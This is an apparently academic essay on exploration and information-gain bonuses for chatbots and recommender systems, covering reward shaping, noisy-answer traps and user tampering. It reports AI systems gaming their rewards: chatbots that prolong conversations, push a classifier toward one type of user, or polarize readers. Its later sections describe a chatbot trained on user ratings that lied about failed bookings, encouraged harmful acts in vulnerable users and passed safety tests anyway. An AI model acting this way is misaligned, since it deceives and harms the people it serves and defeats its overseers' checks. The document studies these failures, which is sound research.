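These results are weak evidence about real pupils, because language models played the teacher, the student, the classifier and the judge. There were also only two learning styles, so one good question could reveal which one a student had. *deepmind curio*, a blog post that reviews the work, notes that the simulated student tended to agree with whatever the teacher suggested. A real pupil might object, lose interest or leave. The failures may generalize better than the win rates, because they follow partly from how the rewards are calculated.

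### Conversations that go on too long

The Acc bonus pays the chatbot on every turn for what the classifier already believes. Suppose the classifier is 95% sure of the true type from the first turn onwards. Each turn then pays 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45:

| Length of conversation | Acc (paid every turn) | DiffAcc (paid for improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 15 turns | 6.75 | 0.45 |

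The ten extra turns triple the chatbot's bonus without giving it any new information about the user. They don't need to contain questions, because any conversation that doesn't change the classifier's estimate has the same effect.

Wan and colleagues saw this happen: as training went on, chatbots with the Acc bonus had longer conversations. Chatbots with the DiffLogAcc bonus learned not to prolong conversations, because continuing would earn no more reward. In direct comparisons of quality, the judge preferred DiffLogAcc 81.25% of the time. The longer conversations are the same failure as the endless rallies of the curiosity-driven Pong agents, except that they would also take up a person's time.

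Rewarding the chatbot on every turn has the advantage of encouraging it to learn early. In a conversation of exactly ten turns, Acc gives a total of 4.5 to a chatbot that brings the classifier to 95% on the first turn, and 0.45 to one that does so on the last. DiffAcc gives both 0.45, apart from any discount for later rewards. The Acc bonus therefore causes trouble mainly when the chatbot can influence how long the conversation lasts. Limiting the number of turns would cap the waste, but the chatbot would still have a reason to use every turn allowed.

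Conversation length doesn't explain all the differences in quality. DiffAcc doesn't reward the chatbot for prolonging a conversation, yet it did about as badly as Acc when each was compared with the chatbot without a bonus. When the judge compared DiffAcc and Acc directly on personalization, it chose each about equally often, so giving the bonus on every turn didn't clearly stop the chatbot from adapting to its students.

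### What does the shaping theorem guarantee?

Paying for improvement has a mathematical justification, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a function φ, the potential, that gives every belief a score. For DiffAcc, the score is the probability of the true type, minus chance. The bonus on each turn is then

γ × φ(new belief) − φ(old belief)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Eck, Soh and colleagues proved in 2013 that adding a bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is optimal, even when part of the situation is hidden from the agent.

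The proof depends on cancellation. When the bonuses are discounted and added up, the score of each belief appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After T turns, all that remains is

γᵀ × φ(final belief) − φ(first belief)

If the conversation never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the first term vanishes. The second term depends only on the classifier's estimate before the chatbot acts, so it is the same for every policy. The bonus can therefore guide the chatbot during training without changing which policy is best.

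The theorem guarantees only that the bonus preserves the best policy for the task reward, even if that reward is a poor one. In the teaching task, the reward model didn't account for the student's preference, so the best policy might not either, and a bonus that fully satisfied the theorem couldn't change that. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wan and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis, though their results support it.

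Real conversations also end, so the first term doesn't vanish. In the example above, DiffAcc gives a bonus of 0.45 to a chatbot that has identified its user and none to one that hasn't, which can change which policy is best. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to set the potential to zero at the end, which would subtract the bonus the chatbot had accumulated. For the teaching task, the leftover bonus may be useful because it gives the chatbot a reason to personalize, which the task reward doesn't.

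The theorem also applies whether the bonus rewards being right or being confident, because DiffEnt, which rewards a drop in entropy, has the required form just as DiffAcc does.

### Insisting on the wrong lesson

Of all the chatbots, those that earned a bonus for lower entropy personalized best for students who preferred hands-on activities and worst for students who preferred stories. In one conversation, the student had said they liked learning through stories, but the chatbot kept insisting on hands-on lessons. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the chatbot was trying to get the classifier to assign every student to the same type.

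The table of bonuses shows why this could increase the chatbot's reward. Raising the classifier's confidence from 50% to 95% gives a bonus of 0.71 bits, whichever type the student really is. If the chatbot can do that by filling the conversation with hands-on activities, it can get the bonus without finding out what the student wants. The simulated student's habit of agreeing would make this easier, because its replies would support the wrong answer.

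DiffLogAcc penalizes the same trick. If the chatbot pushes the classifier to 95% confidence, the reward is 0.93 bits when the classifier has settled on the true type and −3.32 bits when it has settled on the wrong one. The classifier would have to be right for about 78% of students to keep the average reward from being negative. If the chatbot treated every student as hands-on when only half of them were, it would lose an average of 1.20 bits per student.

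Confidence and correctness are not always in conflict. Suppose the classifier is right in 95% of the cases where it is 95% sure. DiffLogAcc then pays an average of

0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322 = 0.714 bits

which is exactly what the entropy bonus pays. The two bonuses therefore agree on average as long as the classifier's confidence is justified, and differ when it isn't. The danger is that training rewards whatever raises confidence most easily, which may be to mislead the classifier.

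Even a grounded reward can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a student's replies justify only 70% confidence in one type, but the chatbot could phrase things so that the classifier reaches 95%. The average bonuses would be:

| Bonus | Classifier at the justified 70% | Classifier pushed to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| DiffLogAcc | +0.12 | −0.35 |

DiffAcc more than doubles when the chatbot exaggerates, because its penalty for a confident mistake is no larger than its reward for a confident success. DiffLogAcc is highest when the classifier's confidence matches the evidence. This may partly explain why DiffLogAcc did better on conversation quality, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

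InfoGain has a different weakness. It is never negative, so the chatbot keeps earning reward as long as the classifier's estimate keeps changing. If the classifier goes from 50% to 95% confidence in one user type, the chatbot earns 0.71 bits. If the classifier then returns to 50%, the chatbot earns another 1.20 bits, for a total of 1.91, even though the classifier is back where it began. A swing from 95% confidence in one type to 95% confidence in the other earns 3.82 bits, and so does the swing back.

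A perfect Bayesian reasoner with accurate beliefs about how people reply would not be vulnerable to this. Its beliefs would rarely swing widely, and the chatbot could receive no more than 1 bit of reward from a 50–50 question, on average, over the whole conversation. A language model used as a classifier doesn't guarantee either limit, so a chatbot could make its estimates swing by drawing out contradictory remarks from the user or by making them itself.

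### Was the bonus to blame?

The task reward was partly responsible for the controlling behaviour. The teacher trained without any bonus also learned to exploit this reward, using a teaching style that Wan and colleagues call "role-playing video". It matched neither of the students' learning styles, but the reward model scored it highly. Because the reward model did not account for the student's preference, it did not penalise the teacher for insisting on the wrong kind of lesson.

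By contrast, rewarding lower entropy worked well in the exercise task, where the chatbot earned the task reward only by making the right recommendation for that user. *deepmind curio* reports that success rose to about 84%, not far below the 87.5% achieved with a grounded bonus. Rewarding confidence therefore seems most dangerous when nothing else in the reward depends on understanding the user correctly.

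The chatbot could not change a user's real preferences in either task, because the researchers had fixed each user's type in advance. The teacher could mislead the classifier, but a student instructed to prefer stories still counted as preferring them. With real people, a chatbot could also earn the bonus by changing their preferences, as some recommender systems may do.

### A film recommender with no answer key

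Grounded rewards are difficult to use in practice because someone has to know the right answer during training. Wan and colleagues knew it because they had assigned each simulated user a type. As *deepmind curio* points out, this is somewhat at odds with their aim of personalizing without labelled data about users. A company could train its chatbot on simulated users and then release it to real ones, since the chatbot doesn't need the answers after training. But the company would then be relying on the simulated users to behave like its customers.

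Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, take the other route and reward confidence. They work at Amazon, and trained a small language model to recommend films through conversation. To measure its uncertainty, they have the model produce five separate lists of the five films that the user would most like to watch. They count how often each film appears and calculate the entropy:

- If the five lists contain 25 different films, the entropy is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits.
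- If all five lists contain the same five films, it is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

The full version gives more weight to films near the top of a list. The chatbot's reward for a question or suggestion is the drop in entropy that follows, measured either after the user's next reply or at the end of the conversation. The reward doesn't measure whether the user would like the films.

In the tests, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, played the users, basing each one on a conversation written by a human worker in the INSPIRED or ReDial collection. The recommender had up to five turns to name a film the original person had accepted, or had liked without having seen. Bai and colleagues compared their reward with one from an earlier system, CollabLLM. CollabLLM's reward depends on whether the chatbot found the right film and how interactive another language model judged it to be, with a small penalty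 for length.

| Training reward | INSPIRED: found the film | INSPIRED: turns needed | ReDial: found the film | ReDial: turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 3.37 | 25.4% | 2.94 |
| CollabLLM | 26.6% | 3.12 | 30.0% | 2.86 |
| Entropy drop after one turn | 27.9% | 3.07 | 31.6% | 2.75 |
| Entropy drop over the whole conversation | 27.0% | 3.05 | 32.8% | 2.74 |

On ReDial, rewarding lower entropy worked better than a reward that included the right answer. On INSPIRED, the lead over CollabLLM was small compared with the variation between runs. Even the best version failed to find the film in about two-thirds of conversations.

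These results show neither of the failures from the teaching task. The recommender needed fewer turns, as expected from the arithmetic of a reward based on improvement, although the five-turn limit would have cut short any very long conversations. It also found the right film more often, so it can't simply have become sure of the wrong ones. However, these results are averages over all users, which can hide a pattern like the one in the teaching task, where the entropy bonus helped one kind of student and hurt the other.

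The recommender also had less opportunity to exploit its reward than the teacher did. Bai and colleagues generated pairs of replies and trained it to prefer the one followed by the larger drop in entropy, rather than having it search for higher rewards by trial and error. They had used the CollabLLM reward to build the conversations these pairs came from, and only afterwards relabelled the pairs by entropy. The right films had therefore influenced the training conversations, even though the entropy reward didn't use them.

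Bai and colleagues suggest trial-and-error training as a next step, which would be a harder test. A recommender might learn to mention a popular film early. If the user replied politely, the next lists might fill with similar films, and entropy would fall whether or not the user wanted to watch any of them. But suggesting films can also be an honest way to learn what a user likes. Bai and colleagues note that offering a few and asking for an opinion can reveal as much as a general question about taste.

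Small samples could also distort the reward. Each measurement uses just five lists, so some of the largest drops in entropy may be due to chance, and training would then reward lucky replies along with informative ones. In 300 conversations written by people, entropy fell by an average of only 0.04 bits per turn, whereas one of Bai and colleagues' example replies produced a drop of 1.73 bits. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested other numbers of lists or asked people to judge whether the conversations were useful.

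*InfoPO*, another method from 2026, addresses part of the problem with the classifier. It compares what the chatbot would do next with and without seeing the user's reply. A turn earns the bonus only if the reply changes the chatbot's next step, so the chatbot should get less credit for being swayed by its own words. That change can still be for the worse, so *InfoPO* combines the bonus with a reward for completing the task. It did better than other training methods at clarifying what users wanted and at collaborative coding, and still did well when the researchers changed the simulated user.

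## Do unpredictable people trap a curious agent as a noisy television does?

The simulated users in these chatbot experiments had fixed tastes and mostly answered in line with them. Real people are less consistent. They misread questions, change their minds, and pick at random between options they don't care about. An agent rewarded for surprise might get stuck on an unpredictable person as it would on a noisy television. The closest evidence comes from systems that choose questions for people to answer.

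### Two questions that look equally uncertain

Suppose a chatbot's user is equally likely to prefer stories or hands-on activities, and the chatbot can ask one of two questions:

- **"Is it raining where you are?"** Both types of user say yes half the time.
- **"Do you try out a new gadget before reading the instructions?"** Hands-on users say yes 90% of the time, and users who prefer stories 10%.

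The chatbot expects a yes with a probability of 50% in both cases, so either answer carries 1 bit of surprise. But the answer about the rain reveals nothing about the user, while the answer about the gadget moves the chatbot's belief from 50–50 to 90–10. The formula for the expected gain is

information = uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty

The last term is the entropy that would remain in the answer if the chatbot knew the user's type. The rain question therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the gadget question gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this measure, expected information gain, to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

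Some bonuses leave out the last term:

| Bonus | Rain question | Gadget question, type unknown | Gadget question, type known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprise (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Disagreement between one model per type (variance) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

An agent with either of the top two bonuses has no reason at first to prefer the gadget question. Once it has worked out the user's type, it prefers the rain question and can keep asking it forever. Disagreement and information gain never reward the rain question, so an agent with either of these bonuses avoids the trap, as long as it has an accurate model of how each type of user answers.

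### Questions that people can't answer

Robots have fallen into a version of this trap with real people. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn what someone wants by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. A popular rule at the time, called volume removal, chose the question expected to rule out the most explanations of the person's preferences. For two options, its score works out as

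1 − (p₁² + p₂²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the robot's predicted chances that the person will pick each one. The score reaches its maximum of 1/2 whenever both chances are 50%, so it can't distinguish the rain question from the gadget question.

Offering the same movement twice also guarantees a 50–50 answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that such a question gets the highest possible score, even though the robot can learn nothing from it. The rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at one with a lower score. Even then, it could produce questions such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

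Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in two simulations with 15 people and on a physical robot with 12. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from information gain. Subtracting the person's uncertainty therefore made the questions easier without a separate rule for easiness. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as its model of how people choose.

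Language models can make the same mistake. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of a chatbot that is meant to learn someone's taste in films but asks about their favourite ice cream. The answer is hard to predict and has nothing to do with films. They report that most earlier systems of this kind assumed that the facts being sought fully determine a person's answer. Under that assumption the last term of the formula is zero, so the system picks the question with the least predictable answer.

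Choudhury and colleagues tested both versions on 200 simulated film-watchers, with five questions for each. The full formula led to better recommendations than telling the language model to ask something informative, but choosing the question with the least predictable answer did not. In a game of 20 Questions about celebrities, GPT-4o found the right person 86% of the time with the full formula and 64% without the last term. Computing the last term required no extra calls to the language model.

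### Are close calls worth asking about?

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences must choose which pairs of answers people will compare. *CoAct* (2026) describes a common rule of choosing the pairs where the model is least certain which answer people prefer. This rule doesn't distinguish between the same two kinds of uncertainty, since the model may be uncertain because it hasn't learned what people want or because people have no clear preference.

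Zhao and Jun (2026) nevertheless argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that near-ties are the most informative pairs. They aim to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair. If the model can already reliably predict which answer is better, learning exactly how much better adds little, so questions should focus on pairs where the winner is still in doubt. On existing preference datasets, their method needed fewer comparisons than earlier ones.

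This seems to contradict Bıyık and colleagues, but there are two kinds of near-tie. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains what makes a comparison informative under the standard model of how people choose. With a single feature, such as length, the rule comes down to

information = p(1 − p) × (difference between the options)²

where p is the chance that the person picks the first option. Two identical answers give p = 50%, which makes p(1 − p) as large as possible, but the difference is zero and so is the information. A short answer and a long one can also be a near-tie, if the person likes brevity and detail about equally. That comparison is informative, because even a slight change in how much the person values brevity would tip the choice.

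A person with no preference between two options can still trap an agent that keeps asking until it settles every comparison. In Zhao and Jun's analysis, the number of answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in preference, so halving the gap quadruples that number. With no gap, the agent would never finish. Zhao and Jun rule this out by assuming that every pair has a real winner. Bıyık and colleagues addressed it more directly in their simulations with an "about equal" button, which also reduced the number of wrong answers.

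Close calls can also make poor training material. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had a pool of 30 language models write answers, used several rules to pick pairs, and had another language model judge them. They then used each set of judgements both to fine-tune a chatbot and to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement in benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

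| How the pairs were chosen | Fine-tuned chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The pairs with the most uncertain winners were worse than random pairs for fine-tuning. They were slightly better for training the reward model, but by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. The researchers think pairs with a large gap between the two responses help because judgements of them contain less noise.

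Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit over random selection from a rule that started with the prompts whose answers the model was least sure of, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule did help one fragile model, which lost much of its general ability in some of the runs with random selection. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Language models and other automated judges supplied the preferences in both studies, so the results don't show how an indifferent or tired person would affect either rule.

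### When noise is only missing context

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested their noise-subtracting bonus on a network that learned from pairs of handwritten digits. The second image repeated the first if the first was a 0, and showed a random digit from 2 to 9 if it was a 1. The network learned to predict large errors after a 1, and the bonus for the random pairs fell to the same level as the bonus for the predictable ones.

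Those digits were random. If they had followed a pattern that depended on something outside the image, the network would have learned to predict the same large errors, and the exploration bonus would have shrunk in the same way. The network can only measure how much the outcome varies given its input.

This matters more with people because much of what explains their behaviour is out of view. Suppose a nurse works half the days of the month on an irregular rota, and asks for quick recipes on working days and elaborate ones on days off. For a recipe app that can't see the rota, each request is as unpredictable as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After a few months, the app attributes that bit to the nurse, and the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for asking again. An app that had the rota could predict every request. "The person's own uncertainty" is therefore whatever the model can't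 explain about the person.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to what is worth exploring. It tested eight methods by which a model chooses its own training examples, using four collections of questions about pictures. The methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, because they kept choosing examples the model couldn't learn. Such examples made up 25–30% of the collections. Few were labelling errors. Many required the model to read text in the picture or to know something the picture didn't show, such as what the symbol on a car's bonnet stands for.

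One of the eight methods used the right formula, one designed to maximize information gain, but it was trapped too because its model was wrong. Different versions of the model disagreed about these examples, which suggested there was something to learn, but the model couldn't learn it.

Removing half of the examples, mostly the unlearnable ones, made the methods two to three times as efficient as random selection. But the filter also removed questions about written text. Apps that describe pictures to blind people use this kind of technology, and their users may well want to know what a sign says. Karamcheti and colleagues used the filter only to diagnose the problem. They suggest that a system should recognize and decline questions it isn't equipped to answer.

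If the examples are people, the same filter could exclude those whose answers the model predicts least accurately. This is an inference from work on questions about pictures, but simulations of moral judgements also suggest it. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) considered systems that learn people's values from choices such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Someone might favour the patient with more dependants unless the other has waited more than five years. A model that only adds up points for each feature can't represent this exception, so a person who follows the rule perfectly can look inconsistent. When the simulated person's way of deciding differed greatly from the model's, questions chosen by the system worked no better than random ones.

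An agent that wrongly classifies someone as noisy can also stay wrong, because it then asks them less, gives less weight to what they say, and so gathers little evidence that could correct it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests choosing which annotators to ask as well as which comparisons, since some annotators are more reliable than others. But if the reward model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, an annotator whose preferences are unusual but consistent could look unreliable and receive fewer questions.

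Asking some questions at random would limit the damage, because random selection neither favors nor avoids people the model can't predict. A system can also ask people to explain their choices, an alternative that Keswani and colleagues mention. An app that has no way to represent the nurse's rota could not learn it from any number of further recipe requests, but the nurse could explain it in one sentence.

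### Erratic answers and changing minds

Even with all the relevant context, people can be hard to predict for two reasons. Someone may give erratic answers although their view is steady (stochasticity), or answer accurately while their view changes (volatility). Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, makes this distinction and proves that stochasticity and volatility should affect exploration in opposite ways.

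In his model, a hidden value drifts by a random amount with variance v between observations, and each observation adds noise with variance s. Piray's hidden value is the reward from an option, but it could equally be a person's opinion on a numerical scale. If the agent's uncertainty after the last answer has variance P, it gives the next answer a weight of

(P + v) / (P + v + s)

and the information it expects to gain about the person's current view is ½ log₂(1 + (P + v)/s) bits. Here are three hypothetical people, all with P = 1:

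| Person | Noise s | Drift v | Variance of the next answer | Weight on the next answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 bits |
| Erratic | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.08 bits |
| Changing | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.16 bits |

An agent that seeks the least predictable answer would question the person who answers erratically, even though it would learn the least from them. It would learn the most by asking the person whose view is changing again, because its knowledge of that view is out of date.

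Piray's proof for noise compares an agent that receives clear answers with one that receives noisy answers. The first agent could always add noise to its answers and do whatever the second would do, but the second can't remove the noise, so noise can only reduce the value of asking. The proof for drift relies on the agent's freedom to respond to what it learns. The more the value may have moved, the more the agent can gain by acting on good news and declining to act on bad news.

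He then simulated agents that chose repeatedly among four options over 200 steps. The table shows how much reward each strategy lost compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better:

| Strategy | Options differ mainly in noise | Options differ mainly in drift |
|---|---|---|
| Never explore | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Add a bonus for any uncertainty (UCB) | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| Choose by sampling from current beliefs (Thompson sampling) | 104.8 | 141.8 |
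| Piray's bonus, which separates noise from drift | 74.0 | 103.3 |

The two standard strategies did worse than not exploring at all when mainly noise varied, but never exploring was by far the worst choice when mainly drift varied. In another simulation, the agents had to estimate noise and drift themselves. An agent that couldn't recognize noise mistook it for change and explored the noisy options 2.6 times as often as an agent that could.

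To tell the two apart, an agent has to look at the order of the answers. Under Piray's model, the difference between two answers given k questions apart has a variance of

2s + kv

In the example, this figure is 18 for the erratic person whether the answers are one question apart or ten, but for the changing person it rises from 5 to 32. The agent therefore has to ask the same question several times over a long period before it can know whether asking again was worthwhile.

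The kind of noise in people's answers also matters. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who were inconsistent mainly when two options were close in value. A learner that chose questions by information gain still needed fewer questions than one that chose them at random. When the weights behind each decision varied at random instead, the information-gain learner kept this advantage only if the variation was small.

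In other simulations, people changed their moral views partway through. With few features to consider, the information-gain learner recovered quickly. After a drastic change involving many features, it did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions using answers that no longer applied. Asking people again after their views shift is worthwhile only if the agent also gives less weight to their earlier answers.

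An agent that gets all of this right will eventually leave the erratic person alone. In the example, the erratic person's tenth answer gives only 0.04 bits, and later ones give even less. But the changing person's answers keep giving about 1.1 bits each, so the agent always has a reason to keep asking.

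## Can the agent score better by changing the person?

An agent that earns more from people whose views keep changing has a reason to keep them unsettled, if it can influence how often they change. Other bonuses give it a reason to make people simpler and more predictable. In both cases, the agent raises its reward by changing people instead of learning about them or serving them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls this "user tampering". Being questioned can also change people, but in user tampering the change increases the reward, so training can reinforce whatever the agent did to cause it.

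### Settled or unsettled?

An agent rewarded for certainty scores best with people who are easy to classify. The Ent bonus, for example, rewards a chatbot on every turn for its user model's certainty. A pupil who likes stories and hands-on activities equally would keep the model near 50–50 and the bonus near zero. If the chatbot could persuade that pupil to want only hands-on activities, it would receive the bonus on every later turn. The teaching chatbot that insisted on hands-on lessons couldn't do this because its simulated pupils had fixed tastes, but real pupils' tastes can change.

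An agent rewarded for fresh information does best with people who don't stay the same. Suppose it ends a session 95% sure which of two types a user belongs to, and the type flips between sessions with probability 0.1. At the start of the next session, its confidence should have fallen to

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The entropy of its belief has risen from 0.29 to 0.58 bits, so it can earn about 0.30 bits by becoming 95% sure again. If the type flips with probability 0.5, last session's knowledge is worthless and the agent can earn 0.71 bits. The table follows an agent that starts at 50–50 and ends each of ten sessions 95% sure:

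| Chance of a flip between sessions | Bonus in each later session | Total over ten sessions | Total if the reward subtracts regained uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.30 bits | 3.39 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.71 bits | 7.14 bits | 0.71 bits |

The last column shows that keeping people unsettled raises the agent's score only if the reward leaves out the uncertainty that returns between sessions. If the designer subtracts that uncertainty, the gains and losses cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. A designer could easily omit this subtraction because the uncertainty builds up while nobody is talking to the agent. The incentive also depends on training that gives the agent credit for later sessions, since an agent trained to maximize only its current session's reward should have no reason to prepare for the next one.

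Checking the user model against the truth doesn't remove either incentive. As long as the model's confidence is justified, the grounded bonus DiffLogAcc would also give an average of about 0.30 bits per session for a user who flips with probability 0.1. It normally penalizes confidence in the wrong type, but it rewards that confidence if the chatbot turns the user into that type before the check. The designer could instead check against the type recorded at the start, but that would penalize the chatbot for detecting that someone had changed for reasons of their own.

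### More accurate predictions, or more predictable users

A system that predicts what people will click on can become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigated which kinds of training lead a system to change its users.

In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now, but reduces the next step's error by the other number's entire variance.

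Learners almost never learned this trick under ordinary training, which corrects each prediction by its own error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often settled on the worse prediction. They were still scored on prediction error, but those that happened to make their own future easier to predict scored better and were copied.

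Rewarding an agent only for the present is not a reliable defence either. In another test, the agent was rewarded only for the current step, and the best immediate action made the next step worse. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still gave up immediate reward for later reward in three of five runs, even without population-based training. It tended to repeat its actions, so it credited each action with benefits that the previous one had produced. A chatbot trained one session at a time might make the same mistake.

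Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Its readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and came back more often if they liked the article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of reader. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak early version could pass a test that a better one would fail.

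This recommender closely resembles an agent with an exploration bonus, because the Acc bonus rewards accurate predictions about the user. But the researchers built the readers' responses into the simulation. It shows what a learner can do when it is able to change readers, but doesn't measure how easily news changes real readers.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from changing its surroundings went to another learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by giving each returning user a different copy of the chatbot, but this would lose much of the benefit of learning about that user.

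### What systems learned when clicks and approval were the reward

Most of the other evidence comes from systems rewarded for engagement or approval, without any exploration bonus. Kasirzadeh and Evans began by diagramming cause and effect in a typical news recommender. An article affects whether the reader clicks, and the click produces the reward, as the designer intends. But the article also affects the reader's opinions, which affect later clicks and rewards. An agent that learns to maximize long-term reward can use either path.

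User tampering is "learnable" if the agent can raise its expected reward by affecting the reader's opinions. The agent "exploits" the tampering if it learns a different policy from the one it would have learned had its recommendations not affected opinions. Researchers can check the second condition in a simulation by switching off the effect and training the agent again.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a small recommender with Q-learning on five simulated readers, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each run, it recommended 30 articles to one reader, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The strongly left-wing reader initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. They also included an effect found in some studies of social media, in which seeing articles from the opposing side made readers more attached to their own.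 The chance of a click could not rise above 75%.

With left-wing readers, the recommender's behaviour had three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the run, it tried centrist and left-wing articles and found out which the reader clicked on.
2. In the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although the reader rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles to a reader who was now more left-wing.

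It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and treated readers it had not encountered in training the same way. It gave the centrist reader mostly centrist articles, because it could not polarize that reader.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why the middle phase can pay. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would bring 12 clicks. Suppose instead that the recommender shows seven left-wing articles, then eight right-wing ones, and that those eight are enough to raise the reader's click rate to the 75% limit. The expected number of clicks is then

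7 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.75 = 14.85

The polarizing policy evidently had only a small advantage in the simulation. A simple recommender that chose at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with the source that had done best, scored about as well. Even so, repeated training kept producing the polarizing policy. A company could apparently have avoided polarizing these readers with little loss in score, but its training would not have found the simpler policy unaided.

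The first phase is exploration, and a bonus for learning about the reader would reward it. The bonus would reward the second phase only if polarized readers are easier to predict. Here they are slightly easier, because the uncertainty about whether the reader clicks on a left-wing article falls from 0.97 bits at a 40% click rate to 0.81 bits at 75%. Just as an agent rewarded only for predictability might stay in a dark room, where little changes, it could do better still here by showing the reader articles they almost never click on, since a 10% click rate carries just 0.47 bits.

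Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can also single out the people who are easiest to manipulate. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it had learned several ways to get better ratings:

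- When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
- When users in therapy-like conversations said they wanted to do something harmful, it encouraged them.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made most users give sensible ratings, leaving as few as 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when that hint was removed.

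Adding safety examples until they made up three-quarters of the training data barely reduced the chatbot's harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot still steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original.

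Language models played the users in all these conversations. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real users behave this way.

The chatbot did harm to win approval, which an exploration bonus doesn't reward, so a chatbot with only a bonus for learning about users would have no particular reason to encourage a dangerous habit. The targeting is more likely to carry over. This chatbot learned to tell its users apart because doing so was useful. A bonus for learning about users would reward that skill even when it wasn't useful, and a chatbot that was also rewarded for approval could then use the skill to win it. If the bonus were higher when users were unsettled or predictable, the chatbot would gain most from the users who were easiest to change.

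### When influence is itself the bonus

Some researchers have rewarded influence openly. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave artificial agents a bonus for affecting what other artificial agents did. After each step, the agent considers other actions it might have taken and works out how a second agent would have responded. The bonus is

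Σ p(response | actual action) log₂ [ p(response | actual action) / p(response) ]

where p(response) is an average over all the actions the first agent might have taken. If the other agent turns left 90% of the time after the actual action but only 50% of the time on average, the bonus is 0.53 bits. If it would do the same whatever the first agent did, the bonus is zero.

This bonus uses the information-gain formula, which rewards a probing car when a driver's response reveals something about the driver. Here, the agent earns the bonus when its own action determines the response, whether or not it learns anything.

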